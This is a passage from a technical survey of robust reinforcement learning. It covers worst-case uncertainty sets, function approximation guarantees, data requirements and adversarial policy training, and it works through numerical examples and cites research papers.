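This adds a second number, u, but for fixed τ and u a single next state now gives an unbiased target. In the example, the best choices are τ = 21.75 and u ≈ 15.74. The target is then 9.10 for the best next state, 4.43 for the middle one and −1.89 for the worst, and these average to the correct value, 5.5. Because the gradients contain 1/u, Mandal and colleagues keep u above a small floor ℓ. The floor can only lower the computed worst case, and by at most √(1 + ρ)·ℓ/2.

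### Balls around a deterministic simulator

MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind many robotics benchmarks, is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. KL and chi-square divergences are infinite if q gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under p, so a ball of any finite radius around such a simulator contains only the simulator.

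*Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) works around a similar problem by adding random noise of up to ±0.005 to the actuators. The ball is no longer trivial, but the adversary can only change how likely each noise value is. A heavier payload would send the robot to states that this noise never produces. Mandal and colleagues defend chi-square sets for the narrower case where deployment changes only how often known outcomes occur. Their example is an actuator failure that the nominal model already includes.

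A total variation ball has the opposite defect, because it lets the adversary send the agent to the worst state anywhere with probability ρ at every step. Around a deterministic simulator, the worst-case average is (1 − ρ)v(s′) + ρ min v. Even at ρ = 0.01, the chance of at least one such jump within 100 steps is 63%. A robot in mid-stride could land on its back on the far side of the room, where no change in friction or payload could put it. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, call a closely related set too conservative for this reason.

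Computing min v is also hard, because it requires minimising a neural network's output over the whole state space, which is a nonconvex problem. The minimum may lie in a region the agent never visited in training, where that output is unreliable.

### Wasserstein sets and steep value functions

Wasserstein sets look better suited to physical systems, because they let the adversary move a deterministic next state a short distance, with a larger penalty for moving it further. They are hard to compute with because the minimisation over y covers all states and has to be repeated for every next state. Huang and colleagues stress that the formula holds however steep the value function is, but when that function is a neural network, the minimisation is again nonconvex.

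A bound on the steepness of v would avoid the search. If v never changes by more than K per unit of distance, the worst-case average is at least E[v] − Kρ. In the example, K is 5 and ρ is 0.2, so the bound is 5.5, which happens to be exact. For a large neural network, there is no known fast way to find the smallest valid K. An upper bound on it is easy to get by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance. Five layers that can each double a distance give K = 32, even if no two inputs have the distance between them doubled by all five. If the smallest valid K were 2, the agent would subtract sixteen times as much as necessary.

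Even the exact K can be misleading, because it is the value function's steepest slope anywhere in the state space. The function may be nearly flat where the robot walks safely and very steep where it is about to fall, but E[v] − Kρ subtracts the same amount in both places.

### How large the set should be

As in the factory problem, a small set may leave out the true distribution, and a large one makes the agent too cautious. At a total variation radius of 1, the set contains every distribution, so the worst-case future is the same after every action and the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.

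One principled choice is the smallest radius at which the set contains the true distribution with high probability. With S possible next states and n samples, the expected total variation error of the observed frequencies is at most ½√(S/n). Reducing this bound to 0.1 takes 25 samples per possible next state, for every state and action. Collecting that many samples is feasible for a small table but not for one with 10²⁰ entries.

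Continuous states are worse. The observed frequencies put all their weight on n points, while a continuous distribution gives those points probability zero. The total variation distance between the two is 1 and the KL divergence of the truth from the data is infinite, however large n is. The Wasserstein distance does shrink, but slowly. If the true next states are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, a typical point is about n^(−1/d) from the nearest sample, and probability has to travel at least that far. Halving the radius then takes 2ᵈ times as much data, or about a million times as much for d = 20. (The d that matters is the number of directions in which the next state is random, which can be smaller than the number of state variables.)

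The agent only needs to avoid overestimating the average of one function, v, which is a weaker requirement than covering the true distribution. A chi-square radius of 4/n subtracts two standard errors from the sample average, which gives the usual lower confidence bound and does not depend on d. The argument is weaker when the agent has learned v from the same samples, because v is then likely to be too high where those samples happened to be favourable.

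For an agent trained in a simulator, sampling error is often not the main concern. However many samples it draws, it learns nothing about how the real floor differs from the simulated one. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the radius as part of the model and do not claim that a ball around the data contains the true distribution. In practice, researchers often tune the radius, so the robustness they report describes how a policy performs in particular tests, with no stated probability that the ball covers the real world.

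### Taking the minimum over a few simulators

The simplest replacement for a ball is a short list of simulators. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) adds such a list to MPO, an actor-critic algorithm that trains a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic) together. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the list contains three simulators with different pole lengths. The agent acts only in the nominal simulator. For each step it records, each of the three simulators computes a next state, and the critic's target uses the one with the lowest estimated value.

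This method works with deterministic simulators and doesn't need a dual formula or a radius. Mankowitz and colleagues tested the policies on three perturbations that were not on the training list. They report that the robust policies earned higher rewards than the non-robust versions in nine MuJoCo tasks, with five training runs each. Longer lists gave similar results.

Any guarantee covers only the simulators on the list and random mixtures of them. A pole of intermediate length is not such a mixture. It leads to an intermediate next state, whose value could be lower than the values of the states reached with the shorter and longer poles. The set is also rectangular, so the adversary may change the pole's length from one step to the next. If the simulators are random, they add a further source of pessimism, because the target takes the minimum of sampled values, which on average is no higher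 than the minimum of the true averages.

### Reweighting sampled next states

Zhou and colleagues choose the uncertainty set so that its worst case can be computed correctly from samples. In their double-sampling method, the simulator draws m next states from the same state and action, each with weight 1/m, and the adversary may then change these weights within a limit δ. They define the uncertainty set as the set of distributions that this two-stage draw can produce, so the average of the sampled targets is exactly the worst case.

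With m = 2, as in their experiments, the target is the reward plus γ times

½(v(s₁) + v(s₂)) − δ|v(s₁) − v(s₂)|.

Zhou and colleagues set δ = 1/6. In the three-state example, this gives a worst case of 5.82, with probabilities of about 0.417, 0.330 and 0.253. No state can become more than a third more likely than in the nominal model. If the simulator is deterministic, the two samples are identical and the last term is zero, which is why Zhou and colleagues needed the actuator noise.

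They trained three simulated walking robots this way and changed the joint stiffness or the actuator range at test time. The double-sampling agents scored slightly less in the nominal simulator than agents trained with PPO, a standard way to train policy networks, but lost reward much more slowly as the change grew. On a real wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, their policies reached the target under lopsided actuator noise, while PPO's could miss it. Their theory guarantees convergence if δ < (1 − γ)/(2γ), a bound of about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. A δ of 1/6 meets this condition only if γ is below 0.75. Discount factors in robotics are commonly higher, so these experimental results lack that guarantee.

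Wang and colleagues also resample next states, but they change the training data instead of the value target. Their method, EWoK, uses the fact that the worst distribution in a KL ball is the nominal one reweighted by e^(−v/η). At each step:

1. The simulator draws N possible next states from the current state and action.
2. The algorithm picks one of them with probability proportional to e^(−v/κ), which favours low values.
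3. The agent continues from that state, and any ordinary learning algorithm trains on the result.

With κ = 16.1 and a large N, the example's next states would be drawn with probabilities of about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, as in the KL row of the table. With N = 1 there is no choice of next state, so training is ordinary. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between computing a policy's values exactly and updating the worst distribution shrinks the error by a factor γ each round. That proof uses a separate κ for each state and action, chosen to match the radius. The practical algorithm uses one κ everywhere, so the radius varies from state to state and the adversary is stronger where next-state values differ more.

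Wang and colleagues tested EWoK on Cartpole and three walking tasks with added noise. When they shifted the noise or changed physical parameters such as joint damping, the algorithms generally lost less reward with EWoK than without it. These changes do not fit a KL ball, so the theorem does not explain the gains. In the running task, the more robust agent earned less in the nominal simulator. Lowering κ too far made policies overly cautious, and raising N did not always help.

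Both methods need a simulator that can sample next states repeatedly from the same state, which real equipment cannot do. Huang and colleagues replace the simulator with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. It learns from recorded transitions and then generates m next states for any state and action. The agent inserts these into one of the four distance formulas. Their bounds include a separate term for the error from using a finite m. The work is purely theoretical, and its proofs assume that the nominal model can move from any state to the neighbourhood of any other in one step. This assumption rules out deterministic simulators and most physical systems.

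### Limiting the change in average features

Zhou and colleagues' other set uses an integral probability metric (IPM), which measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the averages of any test function in a chosen class under the two distributions. Suppose v is linear in a vector of features, v(s) = b + w·ψ(s), and the test functions are all functions of this form whose weight vector has length at most 1. The set then contains every q whose average feature vector is within δ of the average under the nominal distribution.

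The adversary's problem again becomes the factory problem, and the worst-case average is E[v] − δ‖w‖. The term δ‖w‖ does not depend on the next state, so one sample is enough and no search is needed.

The formula also allows q to have negative entries. Zhou and colleagues show that this makes no difference for small δ if the nominal model gives every next state some probability. A deterministic simulator gives probability to only one next state, so the formula may be too pessimistic in that case, though it is still a valid lower bound. For neural value functions, Zhou and colleagues penalise the size of all the network's weights except the final bias. The linear result suggests this penalty but does not prove that it is correct for neural networks.

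With δ = 10⁻⁵ and no added noise, the IPM agents also lost reward more slowly than PPO under the same physical changes. In the nominal simulator they did about as well as PPO and sometimes better, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the penalty making the network easier to train. Easier training could also explain some of their advantage under the physical changes.

Later papers use the IPM set for constrained problems, in which the agent must also keep some cost below a limit. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) applies the same kind of weight penalty to neural value functions, and reports that this takes little computing time and performs better than an adapted earlier algorithm. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) evaluates robust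 values separately from the policy update, so its method works equally well with an IPM set or a norm ball.

### Perturbing parameters or the next state

Other methods describe the uncertainty in physical terms. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, let the transition distribution depend on parameters such as friction, and let the adversary move them by up to α from their nominal values. Since the distribution is generally not linear in friction, they use its slope at the nominal parameters. If g(s′) is the gradient of the probability density of s′ with respect to the parameters, the agent subtracts

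α ∫ ‖g(s′)v(s′)‖ ds′

from its ordinary target. A linear approximation of this kind is reliable only for small changes. The norm inside the integral also lets the adversary pick a different friction for each possible next state. One odd consequence is that adding 100 to every value changes the penalty, although it does not change how much the agent stands to lose.

Many agents have no formula for the transition distribution, so Zhang and colleagues place a Gaussian around each observed next state and treat its mean as the uncertain parameter. This in effect lets the adversary shift the next state slightly. They also propose stretching the uncertainty set along the parameters that affect the value most. In a toy task where a particle slides towards a target, this replaces a circle of possible friction changes with an ellipse of half-widths 0.8 and 0.6. They report more robust policies on a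 simulated control benchmark and on a real four-legged robot.

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) perturb the next state directly. They generalise the Wasserstein distance by letting the user choose the cost of moving from one next state to another. They prove that, under mild conditions, the adversary can produce the worst-case distribution just by shifting each next state the nominal model produces, while keeping the average cost within a budget. In their experiments, the cost depends on the relative change in each coordinate's movement, so overshooting every movement by 20% has a cost of 0.04.

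The agent uses the shifted states only to compute its targets, so it needs no adjustable simulator and can collect data from real equipment without interference. The method also works when transitions are deterministic. Queeney and colleagues report that, in simulated control tasks with safety constraints, the method made policies considerably safer under disturbances than standard safe reinforcement learning did.

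However, the shifts are learned, and training may not find the worst ones. In the dual formulas, a poor choice of τ or η makes the computed worst case too low, provided the averages under p are exact. A poor choice of shift instead makes it too high, so the agent overestimates what its policy can guarantee.

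## Replacing the table with linear or neural value functions

Each worst-case update in the previous section produces a target value for one state and one action, which a table can store exactly. When there are too many states for a table, the agent instead adjusts the weights of a linear function or neural network to approximate many targets at once. Any guarantee then depends on how well that function can fit the targets and on which states and actions the agent has data for.

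### What a table guarantees and how much data it needs

Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can guarantee after taking action a in state s. If a table gives Q to within e for every state and action, always choosing the action with the highest entry guarantees a return within 2e/(1 − γ) of the best possible guarantee. Repeating the robust Bellman update produces a table this accurate because the update is a contraction. The bound holds even in states the agent rarely visits, which matters because the adversary may send the agent to those states.

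Data are easiest to collect with a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any chosen state and action. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this setting. Unless some assumption links different states, samples for one state-action pair give no information about another, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Dividing 17 sensor readings into ten bins each gives 10¹⁷ states. Sampling one next state from each of them for a single action would take about 3,200 years at a million samples per second.

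Learning from a single long run also requires more data as the number of state-action pairs grows. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee and Tsukamoto, 2026) restates a bound for tabular robust Q-learning, which updates one table entry after each observed transition. For an error of ε, the run must be at least a constant times 1/(μ(1 − γ)⁵ε²) steps long, where μ is the frequency of the least visited state-action pair. Since μ is at most one divided by the number of pairs, the required length grows at least in proportion to that number.

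### Fitting can undo the contraction

An example with two states, A and B, shows what can go wrong without a table. Every reward is zero, so the true robust value of both states is zero. From either state, the nominal model moves to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. The adversary may shift up to 0.2 of this probability. The agent has a single weight θ and represents the value of A as θ and the value of B as 2θ, so it can represent the correct values with θ = 0.

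If θ starts at −1, the values of A and B are −1 and −2. The adversary raises the probability of B to 0.3, which makes the worst-case average −1.3. With γ = 0.99, the target is −1.287 in both states. A table would store these targets, and the largest error would fall from 2 to 1.287. The formula cannot give both states the same non-zero value, so the agent fits the targets by least squares, with weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B to match its data. The best fit is θ = −1.089, which puts the value of B at −2.178 and increases the largest error. Every further round multiplies θ by 1.089, and after 100 rounds θ is about −5,000. Without the adversary, θ would shrink by 8% per round.

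The robust update reduces the largest error over all states, known as the maximum norm. The least-squares fit finds the closest function that the formula can represent, a step called projection, but it measures closeness by an average over the states in the data. It can therefore leave a large error in B, which is rare in the data, even though the adversary visits B three times as often.

Combining robust updates with projection converges if the adversary stays close enough to the data. Suppose the agent is evaluating a fixed policy, and no allowed model makes any transition more than α/γ times as likely as it is in the data, for some α below 1. In each state, the robust updates of two value functions then differ by at most α times the average absolute difference between the two functions over next states in the data. If the data come from a long run, next states have the same overall frequencies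 as states, so each update multiplies the average squared difference by at most α². Projection cannot increase this difference, so the combined procedure is a contraction.

*Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (Tamar, Mannor and Xu, 2014) uses a condition of this kind to prove that its projected method converges, and demonstrates the method on a simulated option-pricing problem. Mandal and colleagues call the condition transition dominance. It is very restrictive when γ is close to 1, and at γ = 0.99 no transition may be more than about 1% more likely than in the data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. In the two-state example, it lets the adversary shift only about 0.001 of probability, but the procedure converges for shifts up to about 0.094.

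In the three-state example from the previous section, a total variation radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise the probability of the worst state from 0.2 to 0.3. Transition dominance then requires γ below 2/3, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 2% of an immediate one. If an allowed model gives positive probability to a transition that never occurs in the data, the condition fails for every positive γ. Transition dominance also explains the limit on δ in the double-sampling method of Zhou and colleagues. With two samples, no next state can become more than 1 + 2δ times as likely, so transition dominance requires γ(1 + 2δ) < 1, or equivalently δ < (1 − γ)/(2γ).

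*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) proves contraction under the stronger requirement that α² plus another non-negative term be below 1/2, which limits α to less than 0.71.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) avoids repeated fitting. It defines an error measuring how far a linear value function is from the projection of its own robust update, and reduces this error by gradient steps, after smoothing the adversary's choice so that the gradient exists. In the two-state example, the unsmoothed error is zero only at θ = 0, so gradient steps would find the right answer. In general, as Mandal and colleagues point out, the method is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. The guarantee also applies only to estimating the value of a given policy, not to finding a good one.

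### Features that match the dynamics

Fitting causes no error if every target has the same form as the formula. The factor model from earlier, with its known weights uᵢ(s, a) and unknown factors wᵢ, achieves this. Papers on linear function approximation usually call an uncertainty set of this kind d-rectangular, where d is the number of factors. If the reward is also linear in the weights, so that r(s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a)cᵢ, the robust update for any v is

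Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) [cᵢ + γ min over wᵢ of wᵢ·v].

The bracketed term does not depend on the state or action, so the result is exactly linear in the weights. The agent solves d worst-case problems per round, regardless of the number of states.

The amount of data can then depend on d instead of the number of states. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) summarises results for robust linear models whose data cover the relevant states well enough. Over K episodes of H steps, the total shortfall from the best robust return is of order dH·min(H, 1/σ)·√K, where σ is the total variation radius, so the average shortfall per episode falls as 1/√K. The bound improves as σ grows because the adversary can ruin the episode with probability σ at each step, so rewards more than about 1/σ steps away count for little.

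The factor model does not suit a deterministic physics simulator. If an action has only one possible next state, every factor with positive weight must also lead only to that state. With d factors, the model can then have at most d different next states in total, while a walking robot has a continuum of them. Even for random dynamics, someone has to know the right weights in advance.

The uncertainty must also apply to the factors. If an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability u, and otherwise to a state worth 0, its expected value, 10u, is linear in u. With a chi-square ball of radius 0.04 around each action's own distribution, the worst-case value is 0 at u = 0, 4 at u = 0.5 and 10 at u = 1, so it is not linear in u. This is a small example of a problem that Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) describe in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*: a robust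 value function may have no good low-dimensional approximation even when the ordinary one does.

Mandal and colleagues keep the linear formula for Q but do not require linear dynamics. Their agent learns from a single trajectory in blocks, each with two stages:

1. It freezes the current Q and learns the two extra numbers in its chi-square formula, τ and u, also as linear functions of features.
2. It fits a new Q to the resulting targets, and this becomes the frozen Q for the next block.

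If the fit in each block is within e of the exact robust update for every state and action, the accumulated error is at most e/(1 − γ), plus a starting error that shrinks by a factor of γ per block. The argument only needs the exact update to contract, not the projected one, so the result holds for every γ below 1. It assumes that the trajectory visits all state-action pairs, that the influence of its starting state fades over time, and that the features vary enough in the data to determine the weights.

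However, e includes the error that the features make unavoidable. The agent in the two-state example also freezes its targets in each round, but it still diverges because its formula cannot represent two equal non-zero values. So the bound of Mandal and colleagues is informative only when the features can represent the updates well. The trajectory length needed for an error of ε then grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data.

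### Completeness, coverage and exploration

Neural networks can represent many more functions than a fixed set of features. Huang and colleagues cite robust fitted Q-iteration (Panaganti and colleagues, 2022), which learns from recorded transitions with a general function class and a total variation set. In outline, the agent starts each round by learning τ in the dual formula as a function of the state and action, maximising the average of the formula over the data. If the class of functions for τ is rich enough, this also finds the best τ for each state and action. The agent then fits Q to the resulting targets, as in ordinary regression. As in the previous section, one recorded next state per target is then enough, provided the agent knows the lowest value of any state. That value might be zero, for example, if falling over ends the episode and rewards are never negative.

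According to Huang and colleagues, the guarantee requires completeness and coverage as well as a good enough class for τ. Completeness means that applying the robust update to any function in the agent's class gives a function that is also in the class, or close to it. This is a stronger requirement than being able to represent the true value function. The formula in the two-state example can represent that function but is not complete. Enlarging a class can make completeness fail, because the class must also represent the update of every added function.

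Coverage means that the recorded data include enough of the states and actions that matter. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a region that makes up 0.1% of the data, an average squared error that is small on the data could be a hundred times as large under that policy. In the robust problem, the data must also cover the states that the policy would reach under the worst allowed model, and these states may be rare under the nominal one.

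An agent that learns online can collect the data it lacks. Ghosh and colleagues (2025) analyse one that keeps track of the value functions consistent with its data and explores optimistically. They measure the difficulty of exploration by a robust version of the Bellman-eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each one can still reveal a large error in some candidate value function that looked accurate under all the earlier ones. If the dimension is small, the agent soon stops finding such errors. Its total shortfall then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and the number of states does not appear in the bound.

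This analysis allows only models whose next states the nominal model can also reach. Ghosh and colleagues note that without this restriction, the amount of data needed could be exponentially large, since an agent in the nominal environment might almost never see the states that determine its worst case.

Their 2026 paper extends the approach to several agents with different goals and replaces the Bellman-eluder dimension with a measure suited to their interactions. In experiments with total variation uncertainty, the method withstood changes in the transitions much better than its non-robust version and remained competitive with an exact tabular method. The paper's bound also contains the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. A small network with 23 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 5,761 weights. If these are stored as 32-bit numbers, the natural logarithm of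 the number of functions the network can represent is up to about 128,000. Even if the term's other constants were only 1, the bound would rule out the largest possible shortfall only after about 128,000 episodes.

These conditions are all hard to check for a real network. Completeness concerns every function the network could represent. One can test it by choosing random weights, computing the robust update and trying to fit the network to the result. A bad fit is evidence that completeness fails or that training was poor, but good fits for a few choices of weights do not prove completeness. Someone with an adjustable simulator can measure coverage for particular policies and models, but not for every model in a large set. The Bellman-eluder dimension has useful bounds for tables and linear models, but there is no general way to compute it for a large network.

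### Learning rates for ReLU networks

An assumption of smooth dynamics can replace the completeness assumption. If a small change in the state or action changes the distribution of next states only slightly, the average next-state value also changes only slightly, even when the value function is jagged. Huang and colleagues prove the same for the worst-case average under all four of their uncertainty sets. Every robust update is then a Lipschitz function, one whose slope is bounded, and a large enough neural network can approximate it. They use ReLU networks, whose nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero.

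Their main assumptions are:

- States and actions fill unit cubes, and the agent knows the reward function, which is Lipschitz.
- The nominal next-state distribution has a smooth density that lies between two positive constants everywhere in the state cube.
- The recorded data have at least some minimum density throughout the cube of states and actions.
- In each round, the agent collects n fresh, independent transitions for the critic, with only one from each run.
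- Training finds the exact minimum of a nonconvex objective over networks with limited slopes.

The density assumption excludes deterministic simulators (see the previous section). The assumption about the recorded data is also hard to satisfy in many dimensions. Walker2d, a standard simulated walking task, has 17 observation variables and 6 action variables. If the recorded data stay within the middle half of each variable's range, they cover about one eight-millionth of the 23-dimensional space of observations and actions.

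For the chi-square set, the critic's root-mean-square error falls as n^(−1/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors and errors from the other samples the method uses. Here n is the number of transitions and d is the number of state and action dimensions, which is 23 for Walker2d. Halving the error therefore takes 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as many transitions. Counting only the 17 observation dimensions would reduce this factor to 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. The proven rates for the other three sets are slower. The required network also grows with the data, and for a million transitions the formula gives layers of about 330,000 units, up to a constant factor.

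The guarantee for the final policy is weaker still. The bound on the gap between its robust return and the best possible falls as n^(−2/((d+2)(d+3))). With d = 3, as for a pendulum described by its angle, speed and motor torque, halving this bound takes about 33,000 times as many transitions. For Walker2d it takes 2³²⁵ times as many, or about 10⁹⁸. The nominal model also needs enough recorded data. For all the sets except KL, a critic sample of only 1,000 requires more than 10¹¹ recorded transitions if the density has smoothness 1, again ignoring constants.

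These are upper bounds, and actual training could need far less data. But the chi-square rate for the critic matches the best rate any method can achieve when learning an arbitrary Lipschitz function of d variables from noisy samples. A method can therefore do much better in high dimensions only on problems with more structure than smoothness.

### Low-rank policies

Walking robots may have such structure. *ADARL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Tiwari and colleagues, who show that under certain conditions the states an agent can reach lie on a surface whose dimension grows with the number of action variables, not state variables. *ADARL* uses a dimension of one more than twice the number of action variables, which gives 13 for Walker2d. Data on such a surface leave most of the cube empty, which conflicts with the density assumptions of Huang and colleagues.

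Li, Leng and colleagues propose AdaRL, a method meant to match the network to the task's lower dimension. It inserts a narrow linear layer between two ordinary layers, which limits the rank of the weight matrix connecting them. The rank is the number of independent directions the matrix can carry. Training starts with a high rank. After every 0.7 to 1 million policy updates, the algorithm computes the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of each direction. It keeps the strongest directions, up to 98% of the total strength, and drops the rest. Between cuts, it trains the network with SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm.

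This method trains the agent to maximise its average return, without looking for a worst case. In the experiments, body dimensions, gravity or wind vary from one training episode to the next. The table shows the paper's reported returns and ± ranges. RNAC is the robust actor-critic method of Zhou and colleagues. Parseval regularisation keeps weight matrices close to orthogonal.

| Task | AdaRL | Tiwari and colleagues | Parseval | RNAC |
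|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,110 ± 323 | 1,850 ± 235 | 1,411 ± 457 | 1,542 ± 63 |
| Walker2d | 3,992 ± 567 | 3,281 ± 179 | 2,368 ± 1,347 | 1,907 ± 621 |
| Ant | 3,067 ± 112 | 2,720 ± 225 | 2,063 ± 381 | 1,022 ± 231 |
| Humanoid | 5,429 ± 50 | 5,255 ± 757 | 458 ± 76 | 2,351 ± 443 |

All these returns come from tests in the nominal simulator, so they don't measure robustness. They show that AdaRL still performs well there after training under varied conditions. Li, Leng and colleagues also changed torso and foot lengths at test time in Hopper and Walker2d. AdaRL did better than the method of Tiwari and colleagues in most of these tests, which did not include RNAC. In the table, RNAC kept its original PPO-based training while AdaRL used SAC, so some of the difference between them may come from the training algorithm.

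The accompanying theorem, which covers linear features, bounds the error in the weights when the agent keeps only the r strongest directions of its feature matrix. Keeping weak directions amplifies errors caused by the varying dynamics, but dropping them loses information. The theorem's assumptions give the matrix full rank, so r cannot exceed the true rank, although the discussion of the theorem considers that case. The theorem does not bound the worst-case return. Li, Leng and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee for the neural algorithm and rely on experiments, in which the rank settled near the value identified by Tiwari and colleagues when the threshold was 98%.

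### What the theorems cover

None of these theorems covers a deep network as researchers usually train it. Mandal and colleagues develop their theory for finite problems and fixed linear features, and they describe their neural pendulum experiment as outside it. Huang and colleagues include neural networks in their theory, but they assume exact optimisation.

Banerjee and Tsukamoto avoid the difficulty by using a network only to initialise the table. They train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the table of Q values from a written description of a maze. Ordinary tabular robust Q-learning then improves this table. The convergence theory applies to the final table, and a better prediction only reduces an initial error that would fade anyway. In their tests, starting from the prediction sped up convergence.

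The method also bounds the network's prediction error. It measures the network's largest error on each of a set of other tasks whose exact tables are available, and uses a high quantile of these errors as the bound for a new task. The bound holds with a chosen probability if the new task and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Because the method needs exact tables, it is limited to small problems.

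In principle, one can check a trained Q network without knowing how it was trained. If the network's output differs from its own robust update by at most e for every state and action, it is within e/(1 − γ) of the true robust values. At γ = 0.99, a gap of at most 0.1 everywhere guarantees an error of at most 10. The check requires neither completeness nor coverage, but it requires finding the largest gap over all states and actions, and computing each gap means solving a worst-case minimisation. Testing sampled states gives only a lower bound on the largest gap. A limit on the slopes of the network and its update would extend the check to points between samples, but a grid with ten points along each of Walker2d's 23 state and action dimensions has 10²³ points.

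## Training a policy against an adversary

The methods in the last two sections compute a worst case inside every value update. Another approach treats the max-min problem as a game between two learners. One adjusts the policy to raise the return, and the other adjusts the perturbation to lower it. The aim is to reach a saddle point, where neither learner can gain by changing alone. For convex problems, a classical theorem shows that a saddle point exists, and simple procedures find it.

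### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Suppose the agent chooses x to maximise f(x, y) and the adversary chooses y to minimise it. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

max over x of min over y of f(x, y) ≤ min over y of max over x of f(x, y).

By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal if both players choose from compact convex sets and f is continuous, concave in x and convex in y. The order of play then does not matter, so the agent loses nothing by announcing its x in advance. Von Neumann proved the theorem for matrix games in 1928, and Fan and Sion extended it in the 1950s (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023, *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*).

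Without these conditions, the order of moves can matter a great deal. Let f(x, y) = (x − y)², with x and y both between −1 and 1. If the agent moves first, the adversary copies its choice and the payoff is 0. If the adversary moves first, its best choice is y = 0, and the agent earns 1 by picking x = −1 or x = 1. The theorem does not apply because f is convex in x, not concave. If the agent may toss a coin to choose between −1 and 1, its expected payoff is 1 + y², so it can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1 even when it moves first.

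Repeated play can also reach a saddle point when the payoff f is concave in the agent's choice x and convex in the adversary's choice y. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) gives a standard proof. In each round the agent picks an x and the adversary answers with the exact worst y. The agent's regret after T rounds is the extra total payoff it could have earned by playing the best single x against all those answers. Because the answers are exact and f is concave in x, the average of the agent's choices guarantees at least the average payoff it received. Because f is convex in y, no x earns more against the adversary's average choice than that average payoff plus regret/T. The average x is therefore within regret/T of the best possible guarantee.

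One rule that keeps regret low is to pick the x that scores best against all the adversary's past choices, after subtracting a penalty that discourages large jumps. The rule's regret grows in proportion to √T, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

### A game that defeats simple gradient steps

If both players take small gradient steps at the same time and keep the final result, they move away from the solution even for f(x, y) = xy, which is linear in each choice and has its saddle point at x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the maximising player changes x to x + 0.1y and the minimising player changes y to y − 0.1x. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so after 100 steps the players are about 1.64 times as far from the solution as when they started. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't stop it. If the players take turns instead, they circle the solution without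 approaching it. If x and y are limited to between −1 and 1 and each player trains until it has fully exploited the other, they jump between the corners of that square forever.

The average over one full cycle of corners is the solution, which is why the proof above uses averages. Adding a penalty can also help. Subtracting 0.1x² from the payoff and adding 0.1y² gives both players a reason to stay near zero, and 100 simultaneous steps then reduce their distance from the solution to about 22% of its starting value. The penalty doesn't change the solution in this game, but penalties generally do.

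For the same game, So and colleagues show that the agent reaches the saddle point by taking gradient steps on the average of the adversary's past choices, but not with ordinary simultaneous steps.

### Why policy gradients can still find the best policy

The minimax theorem does not apply directly to policies, because the return is not concave in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent in state A can go left to B or right to C. Going left again from B earns 1, going right again from C earns 2, and all other moves earn nothing. Always going left returns 1 and always going right returns 2. Tossing a fair coin in every state is the midpoint of these two policies, but it returns only 0.75. If the return were concave, the midpoint would return at least their average, 1.5.

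The agent can also get stuck always going left if every episode starts in A. Going right slightly more often in A lowers its reward, because it then goes left in C. Changing what it does in C has no effect, because it never gets there. The agent doesn't get stuck if episodes start in all three states equally often. It then learns to go right in C, after which going right in A also increases its reward.

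With enough variety in the starting states, tabular problems have the gradient dominance property described earlier, which rules out such traps. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for the worst-case return under one (s,a)-rectangular set. A policy's shortfall is at most

1/((1 − γ)μ_min)

times the largest improvement that the gradient predicts from switching to any other policy, where μ_min is the probability of the least likely starting state. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, this factor is 100,000. A predicted improvement of 0.001 would then leave room for a shortfall of 100, which is the most any policy could lose if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound guarantees the right destination but says little about a policy that has nearly stopped improving.

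In Wang and Zou's uncertainty set, the adversary may, with probability R, replace the next-state distribution with any other. The worst-case average value of the next state is then 1 − R times the ordinary average plus R times the lowest value of any state, so the algorithm doesn't need to search over models. Wang and Zou prove that it converges to the best robust policy if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that a smoothed version gets within ε of the optimum in O(1/ε³) steps. Both results assume a tabular setting and exact gradients, but they also prove that a sample-based version finds the best policy in the same setting.

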